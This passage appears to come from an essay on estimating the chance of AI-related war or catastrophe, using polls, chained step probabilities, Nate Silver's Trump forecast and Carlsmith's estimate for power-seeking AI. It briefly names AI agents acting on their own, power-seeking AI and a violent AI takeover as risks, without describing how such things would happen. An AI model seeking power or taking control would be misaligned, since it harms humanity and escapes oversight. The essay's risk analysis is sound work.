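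In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). We can't infer from this how likely they think extinction is, because a person can be very concerned about a 1% chance of it. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This is some support for the older fear of war between states with intelligent machines, though the question also covers terrorists and criminals.

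An earlier poll came closer to asking about probability. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed around the start of June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Either many people don't act on their beliefs about distant disasters, or they said "likely" without meaning that they expected to die.

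### Multiplying the steps

Without a direct estimate of the chance of war over AI, one can multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Here is an example for a preventive war in the next ten years, with invented numbers. Each number is the probability of a step if the earlier steps have happened.

1. A great power's leaders become convinced that a rival's AI will soon give it a decisive strategic advantage: 40%.
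2. They conclude that sabotage or force could stop it: 30%.
3. The two sides fail to reach a settlement, and the attack goes ahead: 50%.
4. The fighting grows to the scale of a world war: 20%.

Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%. If the last probability were 60%, the result would be 3.6%. The smallest probabilities could raise the result most, because they have the most room to grow. Raising the third to 100% would double the result, while raising the fourth to 100% would multiply it by five. The fourth also has the least evidence behind it, since no state has ever launched a preventive war on a nuclear-armed great power.

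Multiplying the chances of each step together can easily give too low an answer. Cautious people avoid figures close to 100%, and the effect compounds, so ten steps with an 80% chance each give only 11% overall. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown strengths that make the later ones easier, so the later chances should have been well above 50%.

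The steps towards war are connected in a similar way. Leaders who are convinced that a rival is about to dominate them, and that an attack would work, are probably not negotiating on friendly terms. An analyst who bases the chance of a settlement on ordinary diplomacy will therefore underestimate the chance of war. Carlsmith ran into a related difficulty with power-seeking AI. In 2021 he multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, but he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

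The opposite mistake is to divide a scenario into too few steps, or to judge it as a whole. A vivid story of a war can feel likely even though every added detail makes it less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps makes people notice how many things have to happen.

Even a perfect estimate for one chain of events leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Suppose that preventive war has a 1.2% chance, escalation by automated systems 2%, an AI race that tips a Taiwan crisis into war 3%, and a violent takeover 5%. The chance that at least one of them happens is between 5%, the largest single figure, and 11.2%, their sum. If they were independent, it would be about 10.8%. Ruling out preventive war would remove only a small part of that total.
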